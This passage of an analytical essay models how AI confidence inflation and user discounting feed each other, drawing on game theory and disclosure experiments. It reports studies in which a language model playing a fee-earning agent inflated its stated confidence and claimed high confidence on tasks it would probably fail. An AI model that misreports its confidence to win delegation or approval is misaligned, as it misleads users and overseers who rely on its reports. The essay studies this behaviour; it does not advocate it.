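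If the user never learns (h = 0), the spiral stops after one step. The AI offsets the residual discount once, and the user then reads its stated confidence as 70%. Participants in Vodrahalli's experiments were in this situation because they never saw outcomes. Feedback lets people correct for inflation, but in this model it also drives the spiral, because an AI that keeps offsetting the residual discount has to inflate its confidence again each time the user catches up.

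If the AI offsets the user's whole markdown and the user removes 80% of the inflation, the AI ends up stating 93% confidence. The user correctly reads that as 70%, so the inflation causes no problem between these two. But a newcomer who takes the 93% at face value overestimates the AI's accuracy by 23 percentage points, expecting 7 wrong answers in 100 and getting 30.

A user accustomed to an overconfident AI can trust an honest one too little after switching. After five rounds of full adjustment, the user keeps only about a quarter of the stated log-odds, so they read an honest competitor's 70% as 56%. A developer that refuses to inflate its AI's confidence could therefore suffer because others inflate theirs.

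Even a loop that settles can reach a very high figure. Raising both g and h from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the resting point from 80% to 92%, and raising them to 0.95 moves it to 99.9%. Small errors in estimating how strongly each side reacts would therefore change any forecast a lot, and nobody has measured g. Participants who saw Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI removed most of its inflation, which suggests that h is somewhat below 1 when outcomes are immediate. However, they began with almost no residual discount, so they would not have started this loop.

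### Returning to honesty

If the residual discount r disappears and gh is below 1, the resting point is a = 0, where the AI states its true confidence. Suppose that true confidence is 70%, the AI is stating 93% when r falls to zero, and g = h = 0.8. The user now subtracts only part of the inflation. Because this markdown is smaller than the inflation, the AI needs less inflation to offset it and lowers its stated figure to 85%. The user's markdown then shrinks in response, and the figure falls to 79%, 76%, 74% and 72% as it approaches 70%.

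With full adjustment on both sides, removing the residual discount would stop the spiral without reversing it. The AI would keep stating 93% and the user would keep reading it as 70%, since neither would have a reason to change. If gh were above 1, even slight inflation would grow with no residual discount.

Inflation from training can sustain the loop even when users are not sceptical by nature. Suppose training multiplies the log-odds by 1.25 in every version, whatever users do. The AI's rule becomes a = g × (last d) + s, with s = 0.223, and the resting point becomes (g r + s)/(1 − gh). With no residual discount (r = 0) and g = h = 0.8, the stated figure settles at 83%. The user corrects for only part of the inflation and reads it as 72%, which is slightly too high. Removing people's residual discount would therefore not end the overstatement if training kept adding inflation.

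The fixed value of h is probably the model's least realistic feature. Users have to notice inflation before they can correct it, and small inflation is hard to notice. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) points out that the number of outcomes needed to detect inflation of size D is proportional to 1/D². Detecting five points of inflation takes about 16 times as many outcomes as detecting 20. A user might therefore have an h close to 0 while the AI states 74% and close to 1 by the time it states 89%. Inflation would then seem to work until it was already large.

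### At the top of the scale

If designers kept refitting Vodrahalli's display, the log-odds could keep rising, but the displayed percentages could not exceed 100%. After five rounds of full adjustment, answers with true chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would appear as 78%, 93%, 99% and 99.9%. After ten rounds, a display that rounds to whole percentages would show 98% for the 60% answer and 100% for the other three.

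At that point the user can no longer recover the original figures by discounting. If the three answers shown at 100% are equally common, they will be right 80% of the time on average. The best the user can do is read all of them as 80%, which is ten points too high for the weakest and ten points too low for the strongest. Someone who acts only on answers that are at least 85% likely to be right would now reject all three, including the one that is 90% likely to be right. The spiral stops here because the AI can't show a figure above 100%.

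*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) measured a loss of this kind in a language model, although payment caused it rather than a history of distrust. The model played an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The user was simulated by a rule that delegates only when the task seems likely enough to succeed. On multiple-choice maths questions, the model was already overconfident when asked directly for its confidence, stating 82.2% on average but getting 72.6% right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points.

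The model's stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. It averaged 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but 13.9 points higher in the game. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time in it, although their average stated confidence barely changed.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose from inflated reports over two rounds of a simpler version of the game, in which the model could report only high or low confidence. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the possible gain from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the inflation removed from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not recover that part.

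### When discounting leads to inflation

The loop model assumes that the AI inflates its confidence more when people discount it more. Whether a real system would do so depends on what it gains when people follow its advice. Two simple payoffs give opposite answers. Both use ordinary probabilities because the Brier score does.

In one, the AI pays a Brier penalty for inaccuracy and earns a bonus that rises steadily with its influence. Let p be the true probability, q the stated one, w the weight the user gives to the AI's figure and m the size of the bonus. Leaving out the part of the Brier penalty that the AI cannot change, its expected payoff is

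−(q − p)² + m w q

Raising q slightly adds mw to the bonus for each unit of confidence and costs 2(q − p) in accuracy. The best report is where these are equal:

q = p + mw/2

When a user gives the AI's advice less weight, the AI gains less from each extra point of confidence it states, but its penalty for inaccuracy stays the same. The AI therefore inflates its confidence less as the user discounts it more, and it reports its actual confidence to a user who ignores it completely.

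In the other case, being heeded is all or nothing. The user acts only when wq reaches a threshold t, as when a doctor either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. The AI then needs to state at least

q = t/w

which rises as w falls. More discounting calls for more inflation, until even 100% is not enough. The table compares the two cases for a true 70%, with m = 0.4 and t = 0.6.

| User's weight (w) | Best report with a steady bonus | Report needed to reach the threshold |
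|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 70% (the honest figure is enough) |
| 0.8 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 78% | none is high enough |

With the steady bonus, the two corrections work against each other, and the loop settles instead of spiraling. Suppose the user starts with a weight of 0.8 and subtracts 0.02 for each percentage point of inflation. The AI states 86%, the user cuts the weight to 0.48, and the AI drops to about 80%. The user then raises the weight a little, and the AI's stated confidence moves to 82% and then 81%, close to where it stays, which is still about 11 points too high.

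A threshold produces the behaviour that the loop model assumes. If people act on an answer only when they read it as at least 70% likely, every increase in d requires an equal increase in a, so g = 1. This holds only while getting people to act on the answer is worth the loss of accuracy. If acceptance is worth 0.04 on the same scale as the Brier penalty, the AI will add at most 20 points, because 0.2² = 0.04. It will raise its stated confidence from 70% to 86% for a user with a weight of 0.7, but it won't go to 100% for a user with a weight of 0.6. It returns to the honest 70% for that user, who ignores it.

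The problem is older than language models. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a company expert who misreports demand for some products to steer research money to the expert's own division. A proper scoring rule rewards the expert for accuracy, but the expert also cares about the decision based on the forecast.

Lovén and Tarkoma analyze both kinds of payoff for an AI that needs approval before it can act. When the chance of approval rises linearly with the stated confidence, a Brier penalty makes the AI inflate every figure by the same amount, until the figure reaches 100%. Publishing that amount restores calibration, because everyone who uses the figures can subtract it.

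An approval threshold does not allow this. In their example, the approver would gain from approving any action with more than a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the AI, so the AI will exaggerate the chance by up to 30 points. If the approver requires a reported chance of at least 70%, actions with a true chance of 40% or more get through and the rest do not, which is the ideal result. But the AI reports 70% for every action with a true chance between 40% and 70%. This doesn't hurt the approver, who only decides whether to approve, but a colleague using the figure to decide how much money to set aside for failure cannot tell 41% from 69%. The approver also has to know how much approval is worth to the AI and set the threshold in advance.

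Their mathematics also covers cases between these extremes. Suppose a curve shows how the chance of being heeded rises with the confidence the AI states. When being heeded is worth only a little, the inflation under a Brier penalty is about half that value multiplied by the curve's slope near the honest figure. The effect of distrust therefore depends on how it changes the curve's shape. If users become less responsive to every figure, the curve flattens and inflation falls. If they start to demand 90% where they used to accept 70%, the curve becomes steeper near 90%, and the AI gains more by exaggerating answers that fall just short.

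Real users seem to do some of both. Vodrahalli's participants left their answer unchanged about half the time, which resembles a threshold, and otherwise changed it by varying amounts. Most advice in medicine or software ends in a decision to accept or reject, so thresholds are probably common where the stakes are high. Whether thresholds lead an AI to overstate its confidence also depends on whether its training or design rewards acceptance.

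Arghal and colleagues ran a small test of their simpler game with a language model. They told the model its true chance of success on each task and varied how much the user trusted it. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It exaggerated less often when the user had less trust in its honesty and ability, apparently because it predicted that a distrustful user would turn it down anyway. Most of the effect of trust disappeared once the researchers controlled for the model's estimate of how likely the user was to delegate.

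In nine of the 25 combinations of beliefs that the researchers tested, no report would have persuaded the user to delegate, which fits the lower end of the threshold case. The game could not show the step before that, in which an AI reports slightly higher confidence to a slightly more sceptical user, because the AI could choose only between high and low. In theories of strategic communication, the listener can also anticipate the exaggeration, whereas users in the loop model only react to it.

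### People and machines that adapted to each other

Few experiments let both the person and the AI adapt. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works on AI systems that adjust to people or people who adjust to AI. Neither side adapts in 23 of them, only one does in 20, and both do in seven.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied two-sided adaptation in a game simple enough to predict. A person moved a cursor left or right, which set a number h, while a machine chose a number m. (These are positions in the game, unrelated to the h and m used above.) The person saw a bar whose height showed their own cost and had to keep it as small as possible. The machine had a different cost, and its position was hidden. The two costs were

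person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The researchers chose these so that different ways of playing would lead to clearly different outcomes. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, recruited online.

In the first, the machine updated its position 60 times a second, each time moving a fixed fraction of the way toward the person's position, which lowered the value of its cost function. The fraction was 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. At 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, at 0.003 it took about four seconds to cover half the distance to a stationary cursor, and at 1 it matched the cursor at once.

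With the motionless machine, people settled near −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by moving alone. With the fastest machine, they settled near 0.2. Since the machine followed their moves, they were in effect choosing both positions, and 0.2 is the best choice under that condition. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here the person, takes the other player's response into account. Intermediate speeds shifted people from one outcome toward the other.

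In the second experiment, the machine shifted its behaviour slightly between pairs of trials to measure how the person responded, then chose its best policy given that response. Over ten rounds, play moved toward a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions. By the end, each side's responses to the other matched the equilibrium prediction, though their average positions still differed slightly from it.

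In the third, the machine tried two slightly different ways of responding to the person, compared how well each met its own objective, and moved toward the better one. After ten rounds, it had brought the game close to its ideal outcome. People were still making the best choice available to them, but the machine had changed which choice that was. It did this without estimating what they wanted.

The predicted outcomes, with the costs that follow from the two formulas, were:

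| How the machine played | Person's and machine's positions | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed still | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copied the person at once | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Learned how the person responded | 0.276, 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tested which responses lowered its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues calculated that, near the resting point of the second experiment, each round should leave about half of the remaining distance to that point. The experiment's loop settles because that fraction is below 1, just as the confidence loop settles when gh is below 1.

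In the loop model, users respond to the AI's last move but never to the way the AI reacts to them. The first experiment suggests that people do take such reactions into account, at least when the reactions are fast enough to notice. Changing the machine's speed changed where the game settled, which would not have happened if Chasnov's participants had simply followed the slope of their own cost function at each moment. Users who realized that their scepticism was raising an AI's stated confidence might likewise express that scepticism differently.

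The information people see also affects the outcome. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with five speeds and 30 people in each version, and found the same shift as the machine became faster. They then showed another group a grid of shaded dots indicating the cost at nearby positions. This moved people back toward the Nash outcome, which was worse for them, probably because the dots showed what each position would cost if the machine stayed where it was and so encouraged people to forget that it would move.

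The third experiment is the closest to the confidence problem, because a vendor could test two confidence displays on its users and keep whichever one they followed more. But the game differs from advice-taking in several ways. Participants saw their own cost change many times a second, without noise, while someone taking advice may wait weeks for a single outcome that depends partly on luck. The machine's number had no upper limit, whereas stated confidence cannot exceed 100%. The researchers also wrote both cost functions, and nobody knows the corresponding functions for a doctor and a diagnostic aid. Finally, the machine's number was hidden and did not represent a claim, so participants had nothing to disbelieve. The game therefore has no counterpart to the residual discount, which starts the spiral in the loop model when the AI is honest.

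## Why exaggeration can persist when listeners see through it

Users in the loop model correct for overstated confidence only after it has misled them. Economists who study strategic communication usually assume that listeners know what a speaker stands to gain and expect some exaggeration from the start. In several models, speakers keep exaggerating even though it fools no one, because listeners would underrate any speaker who stopped while others continued.

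### Exaggeration at a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes a game in which a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, called the sender's type, and a receiver doesn't. The sender tells the receiver what the type is, truthfully or not, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the type, while the sender wants it to be higher. Lying has a cost, such as a possible fine or the effort of falsifying records, and the cost rises faster and faster as the lie grows.

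In the invented hospital, the vendor is the sender. The type is the true chance that a suggestion is right, the message is the percentage on the display, and the action is the doctor's reading of it. In Kartik's main worked example, the two sides try to minimize these losses:

vendor's loss = (reading − truth − b)² + k × (display − truth)²

doctor's loss = (reading − truth)²

Here b is how far above the truth the vendor wants the reading to be, and k sets the size of the penalty for lying. Suppose b is 0.1, k is 1, and all true chances from 0 to 1 are equally common.

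If the display were honest and the doctor believed it, a slight exaggeration would cost the vendor almost nothing, because the penalty is squared, and would move the reading in the direction the vendor wants. This is true of weak and strong suggestions alike, so the vendor exaggerates nearly all of them. The doctor expects this and subtracts the exaggeration. The vendor stops adding to it when one more point would cost as much as it gained, which over most of the scale happens at

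display = truth + b/k

or 10 points above the truth. A suggestion with a 70% chance of being right appears as 80%, and the doctor correctly reads it as 70%.

The vendor gains nothing from this exaggeration but would do worse at first if it stopped. If the vendor showed an honest 70%, the doctor would subtract the usual 10 points and treat it as 60%. The vendor's loss would be 0.04, up from 0.02 when it exaggerates as expected. If doctors expected honesty and got it, the loss would be only 0.01, so a vendor might accept some bad months to earn a reputation for honesty. But once doctors trusted the display, adding 5 points would cut the loss to 0.005, and the vendor would be tempted to exaggerate again.

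Removing the percentage would not help either. Kartik also considers senders who can stay silent without penalty and always want the receiver to think their type is as high as possible. In the equilibrium Kartik describes, the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest type, so no sender stays silent.

### Why messages bunch at the top

The AI would have to display 105% for a suggestion with a 95% chance of being right. Kartik shows that strong suggestions cannot all be told apart, however heavily lying is penalized, because the scale ends at 100%. In the example, every suggestion with a true chance above about 86% appears as 100%. The doctor reads 100% as 93%, the average for that group. This reading is correct on average, but the doctor cannot tell which suggestions are the strongest, as at the top of the scale in the loop model.

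The problem gets worse when the penalty for lying, k, is smaller. If k falls to 0.5, the AI reports a true 70% as about 90%, and everything above 76% as 100%. The doctor still isn't fooled on average, but learns less from the reports.

### Readers who take the figure literally

Not every user will know to subtract anything. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, analyze a speaker who addresses a crowd in which some people believe every message literally and the rest decode it perfectly. In the simplest version, lying costs nothing, messages have no upper limit, and the speaker wants the crowd's average reading to be b above the truth. Only the literal readers can be moved, so they have to supply the whole shift:

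message = truth + b/(share of literal readers)

The formula can be applied to log-odds because they have no upper limit. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the developer wants the average reading to be 0.5 higher in log-odds, or about 79%.

| Share of literal readers | Stated confidence | Literal readers' error | Other readers' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79% | 9 points | none to mislead |
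| 50% | 86% | 16 points | 0 |
| 25% | 95% | 25 points | 0 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 30 points | 0 |

As more users learn to decode the figure, the exaggeration grows, and the remaining literal readers are further from the truth.

In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) use a similar model with a limited scale and find that warning naive listeners about exaggeration can reduce the information that reaches everyone. When fewer listeners take messages literally, the speaker exaggerates more, so more messages end up at the top of the scale. Reducing the speaker's stake in exaggerating does not have this side effect. By this reasoning, changing what a vendor earns from accepted suggestions would be safer than teaching doctors to distrust the display.

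### A predictor with a small allowance for error

A limit on measured error can also restrain a speaker. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a designer who may choose any predictions whose expected calibration error stays within a fixed limit. Each prediction is the probability that an event will happen, so a prediction near 0% is as confident as one near 100%. The user takes the predictions at face value.

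Feng and Tang prove that a designer who cares only about what the user does can do best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and reporting those in between accurately. The total error allowed is limited, and a point of error counts the same anywhere on the scale, so the designer puts the error where it brings the largest gain. Merging several kinds of case under one accurate average adds no error, so the designer does that first. The payoffs from the remaining predictions then lie on a curve that is steepest at its ends, so exaggeration gains the most there.

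A designer who always wants the user to say yes has no reason to understate low probabilities. Suppose a doctor accepts any suggestion marked 70% or more, and the aid makes three equally common kinds of suggestion, which are right 65%, 50% and 30% of the time. If the aid showed these true probabilities, the doctor would accept none of the suggestions. If the vendor is allowed a calibration error of 0.05, it can get the most suggestions accepted by marking all of the 65% suggestions and half of the 50% ones as 70%, and showing the true probabilities for the rest. The doctor then accepts half of all suggestions, and those marked 70% are right 60% of the time. A calibration error that looks small in a report can therefore change many decisions when users act on a threshold.

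Feng and Tang suggest that their result may explain why neural networks are often overconfident at both ends of the scale, if the training loss is treated as the designer's interests. The comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge. Their proof assumes that the designer's gain does not depend on what happens, whereas an ordinary training loss depends on whether the prediction was right.

### How well the theory fits AI

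A proper scoring rule is the closest thing in training to a lying cost. The part of the Brier penalty that an AI controls has the same form as the lying cost in Kartik's example. Training that only marks answers right or wrong sets this cost to zero.

After release, the main risk of exaggeration for the developer is damage to its reputation, which depends on someone checking the AI's claims. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models this kind of damage for online platforms. It gives the example of Redfin, a property site that labelled homes "hot" if its algorithm gave them at least a 70% chance of having an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 of these homes in and around Chicago, and 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. Few buyers would track thousands of homes, so the label probably did little damage to Redfin's reputation.

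The theory also requires a sender who gains from being believed. A vendor gains through sales, but a deployed language model may have nothing to gain. If its training rewarded answers without hedges, it may still overstate its confidence, but it will not necessarily adjust when users become more sceptical. That adjustment would have to come from the developer or from later training.

Not all AI models overstate their confidence, whereas nearly every sender in Kartik's model does. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, tended to understate it. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence hardly varied, so it looks more like a sender at the top of the scale in Kartik's model. But a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would look the same.

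The theory's weakest assumption is probably that listeners can undo the exaggeration. Kartik's receiver knows the sender's stake, how much the sender loses by lying, and how common each type is. Real users have to work out the exaggeration from outcomes. Li and Steyvers' participants came close to doing so, but Stanciu and Fiser's did not. Users also seem to misread plain answers with no stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues' participants usually trusted them, while Kartik's receiver would have assumed the worst.

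Users would need little of this knowledge if they had a long record to check. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024), a listener who knows nothing about the speaker compares past forecasts with outcomes and follows the speaker only while the two roughly match. In one example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one passes the test, while one who says 100% and 0% fails. But a forecaster who says only 60% or 40% can also pass, by giving each forecast on a suitable mix of days after rain and days after dry weather. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the test deters lasting exaggeration, but it does not make the speaker share everything they know.

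### A stable language or a growing spiral

In Kartik's model, the speaker's stake and the cost of lying determine the level at which exaggeration settles. Casella, Kartik and colleagues observed this kind of inflated language in a laboratory experiment, *Communication in context*. A sender first promised the receiver a share of $10. The receiver then chose either to play, which let the sender decide how to divide the money, or to take $2 instead. The average promise was $4.90 with one sender and $5.90 when two senders competed for the same receiver. Neither the amounts senders gave nor the amounts receivers expected differed significantly between the two conditions. More than half of the $6 promises led to no payment with one sender, compared with fewer than 20% with two.

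Participants never learned the results of earlier rounds, so they must have inferred from the competition itself that promises would be higher. The experiment shows one shift in what a promise meant, but it did not test whether promises would keep rising if participants played repeatedly and received feedback.

Kartik's receiver has no residual discount, but adding one to the example shows how a cost of exaggerating can prevent a spiral. Suppose the vendor only wants the doctor to read the display correctly, so b is 0, and k is still 1. The doctor undoes any exaggeration and then always subtracts another 10 points. The vendor's best response is to add 10 points. A true 70% appears as 80%, which the doctor decodes as 70% and then reads as 60%, the same reading as if there were no exaggeration to undo. The inflation achieves nothing, but it stops at 10 points because adding more would cost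 the vendor more than it gained, whereas the loop model has no such cost to stop it.

A stable exaggeration can start growing if whatever restrains it weakens as users learn to decode it. This happens when the only restraint is the presence of users who take the figure literally, because each user who learns to decode it reduces their number. It could also happen if the penalty comes from deceiving people rather than from stating a false figure, as *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) assumes. An exaggeration that everyone decodes deceives nobody, so such a penalty would not hold the figure at any particular level. A scoring rule in training is a firmer restraint, because its penalty is the same however users read the answer.

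You need to compare several versions of an AI to tell a stable exaggeration from a spiral, because in any single version both would show an AI that overstates its confidence and users who discount it. If three versions in a row state 80% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, the exaggeration is stable. If stated confidence in those answers rises from 80% to 85% to 90% while users keep reading it as 65%, each correction is probably making the other larger.

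## Similar spirals in human advice, supply chains and alarms

Some of the best evidence that discounting and exaggeration can reinforce each other comes from exchanges without AI. In laboratory experiments, advisers exaggerated more when they had reason to expect recipients to discount their advice. In the chip industry, a manufacturer and its suppliers each became less reliable when the other had been unreliable. Alarms and rain forecasts pose a related problem, because someone who fears missing an event may warn so often that people stop acting on the warnings.

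### Advisers who expect a discount

Advisers have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from giving advice that isn't best for the recipient. A common remedy is to make them disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire, partly because advisers may exaggerate more when they expect the warned recipient to discount their advice.

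Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the first experiment in detail. Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars of coins up close and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value. In one of the two groups with this conflict of interest, estimators could read about it in large type under the suggestion.

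| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

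Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00 but the average guess by only $1.33, so estimators removed about two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Their errors still grew. When they knew of the conflict, their average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, so the errors came from guessing too high for some jars and too low for others.

The coin experiment is a poor test of discounting because nearly everyone underestimated the jars, including advisers with no reason to mislead. Some exaggerated advice was therefore closer to the truth than honest advice would have been, and an estimator who sensibly marked it down could end up further from the right answer.

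Cain and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, published in 2011, by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The 261 participants worked with the same partner for all four rounds. Only advisers saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes, and those who had to disclose a conflict wrote out the statement by hand. Before each of the last two rounds, everyone learned the price of the previous house, and advisers also saw what their partner had guessed.

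Advisers privately valued the houses at about $203,000 on average, whatever their incentives. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,138, and those with a disclosed one suggested $255,394. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by $25,609 instead of $11,216, but that was not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Estimators earned $0.87 per house when the conflict was disclosed, $1.37 when they didn't know about it, and $1.86 when there was none.

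These experiments show both corrections but no growing spiral. Advice was higher with disclosure in every round, and people's overestimates did not change significantly in either experiment once feedback began. Two or three rounds of feedback are too few to rule out a slow spiral.

### Why advisers exaggerated and listeners discounted too little

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, acknowledge that it is puzzling why an adviser who can earn more by exaggerating, and has no scruples about it, would wait for disclosure to do so. The payment scheme may be one reason. In the house experiment, an adviser's bonus stopped rising once the estimator guessed $50,000 too high. As with an approval threshold, an adviser aiming for that point would need to exaggerate more if the estimator discounted the advice more. The adviser would need to exaggerate by about $61,000 if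 the estimator subtracted $11,000, and by about $76,000 if the estimator subtracted $26,000.

Not all advisers reason this way. Loewenstein and colleagues report that, in a follow-up, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group, who expected listeners to dismiss obvious exaggeration, made it less biased.

Disclosure can also worsen advice by making advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, whether or not they expect their advice to be discounted. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) call this moral licensing in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In another follow-up, participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical when the adviser had first disclosed the conflict. Some of the extra $19,000 of exaggeration about the houses may therefore reflect moral licensing rather than a response to expected discounting.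 Moral licensing has no obvious counterpart in a language model trained on ratings, but it might affect the model's vendor. A company that prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer may feel less obliged to make the stated confidence accurate.

Listeners also have trouble correcting for a conflict of interest, because the disclosure does not tell them how much the conflict distorts the advice. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer 50% above or below the truth. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and others that the numbers were random. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. This effect,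 called anchoring, could help an inflated confidence figure keep some influence over users who know it is inflated.

A second opinion can help. In a study by Cain and colleagues, people put less weight on a conflicted adviser's advice when they got it together with advice from an unbiased one. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this seemed to work only under nearly ideal conditions. People had to see both pieces of advice at once, know which adviser had the conflict, and be able to see that the conflicted advice was off.

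FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one repeat of the house experiment, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. The effects on recipients were much less clear. There was little or no sign that they discounted the advice more or guessed less accurately, although they earned less with disclosure when Sah pooled the two studies. There is therefore stronger evidence that advisers exaggerate than that listeners discount. It also seems that advisers can exaggerate to offset a discount they expect, even if listeners never apply it.

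### When disclosure makes advice more honest

In those experiments, advisers could not decline the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when they can. Advisers knew how many of a grid's 900 dots were filled in. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the truth. Advisers earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

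When advisers had no choice about this arrangement, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 28.9 dots to 91.5. Advisees said they trusted the advice less, but on average they did not discount it. Their estimates were 100.2 dots too high with disclosure and 13.9 too high without it.

In the next experiment, advisers could avoid the conflict of interest by choosing to earn $5 for an accurate estimate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict. When they would have to disclose it, 33% did, and the average exaggeration was 7.9 dots, down from 62.1. Most of those who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason, and they earned less on average as a result. Disclosure did not make advisers who still chose the conflict exaggerate more. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who have chosen a conflict find it harder to tell themselves they are behaving well.

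AI vendors are usually in this second position, because they choose how to charge. If a vendor had to tell a hospital that it earns a fee for each suggestion doctors accept, it might switch to a flat fee, which would remove one reason to inflate the displayed confidence. If it kept the fee and printed the disclosure on the screen, it might only come to expect doctors to discount its suggestions more.

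Professional norms may also affect whether disclosing a conflict of interest increases or reduces bias in advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played financial advisers and to reduce it when they played medical ones. Among real financial or medical advisers, it typically reduced bias. Sah's explanation is that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of what others expect of them, and that professionals often learn to put clients first.

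Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, dispute how far such results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best when it is obvious who is lying. In some of Sah's medical scenarios, the adviser knew the recommended option was worse for the recipient, whereas the financial advisers could claim an honest mistake. Two other experiments often cited in favour of disclosure also made bad advisers easy to catch. In one, feedback showed advisees that their adviser had gone outside the range of possible values. In the other, once an investor had chosen to impose sanctions, the system automatically punished every adviser who had given bad advice. Real advisers are rarely caught so easily, and many are biased without knowing it.

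Stated confidence is especially easy to defend in this way. If an AI says it is 85% sure and is wrong, the vendor can truthfully say that this should happen 15% of the time, so no single case can show that the confidence was inflated. But an AI's statements are easier to check in bulk than a doctor's, since a tester can ask the same system thousands of questions with known answers and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right.

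Warnings also do harm when the adviser is honest. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) reports that disclosing a conflict may hurt people in the majority of cases where the conflicted advice is not biased, because they discount good advice. Robertson also found that disclosure was more useful where the adviser knew little more than the recipient, and harmful where the adviser knew much more. Discounting advice in general also does more harm when the adviser knows much more than the recipient.

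In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars in an experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Following advice that one distrusts

People sometimes follow a human adviser because refusing would be awkward. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8% took the ticket when he made no recommendation, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, passengers trusted him less, but 42% took it. They did not want to imply that he was biased or deprive him of the bonus.

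In a related experiment with dice, 81% of people followed bad advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, compared with 52% of those who had not heard about it. The pressure to follow the advice was much weaker when people learned of the conflict from someone else or could change their choice after the adviser had left.

This is a reason to be careful about applying the human results to AI. An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest can lose a listener's trust and still gain their compliance, so the adviser may not notice any discounting to offset. Users probably worry less about giving offense when they reject advice from a diagnostic display. If so, their distrust would affect their decisions more directly, and the vendor would have more reason to react to it.

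Outside the laboratory, people may not react to disclosure at all. Sah and others ran a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic with just over 1,900 patients, some of whom received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's financial ties to industry. In a later survey, 57% of these patients knew about the ties, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital did not differ from that of patients who had received an ordinary letter. Missed and cancelled appointments did not differ significantly either. Sah suggests that patients had a reason to keep believing in their doctor, because finding another one while ill is hard. A doctor whose hospital has already paid for a diagnostic aid might be similarly reluctant to doubt it, but a chatbot user can easily switch to another chatbot.

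### A chip maker and its suppliers

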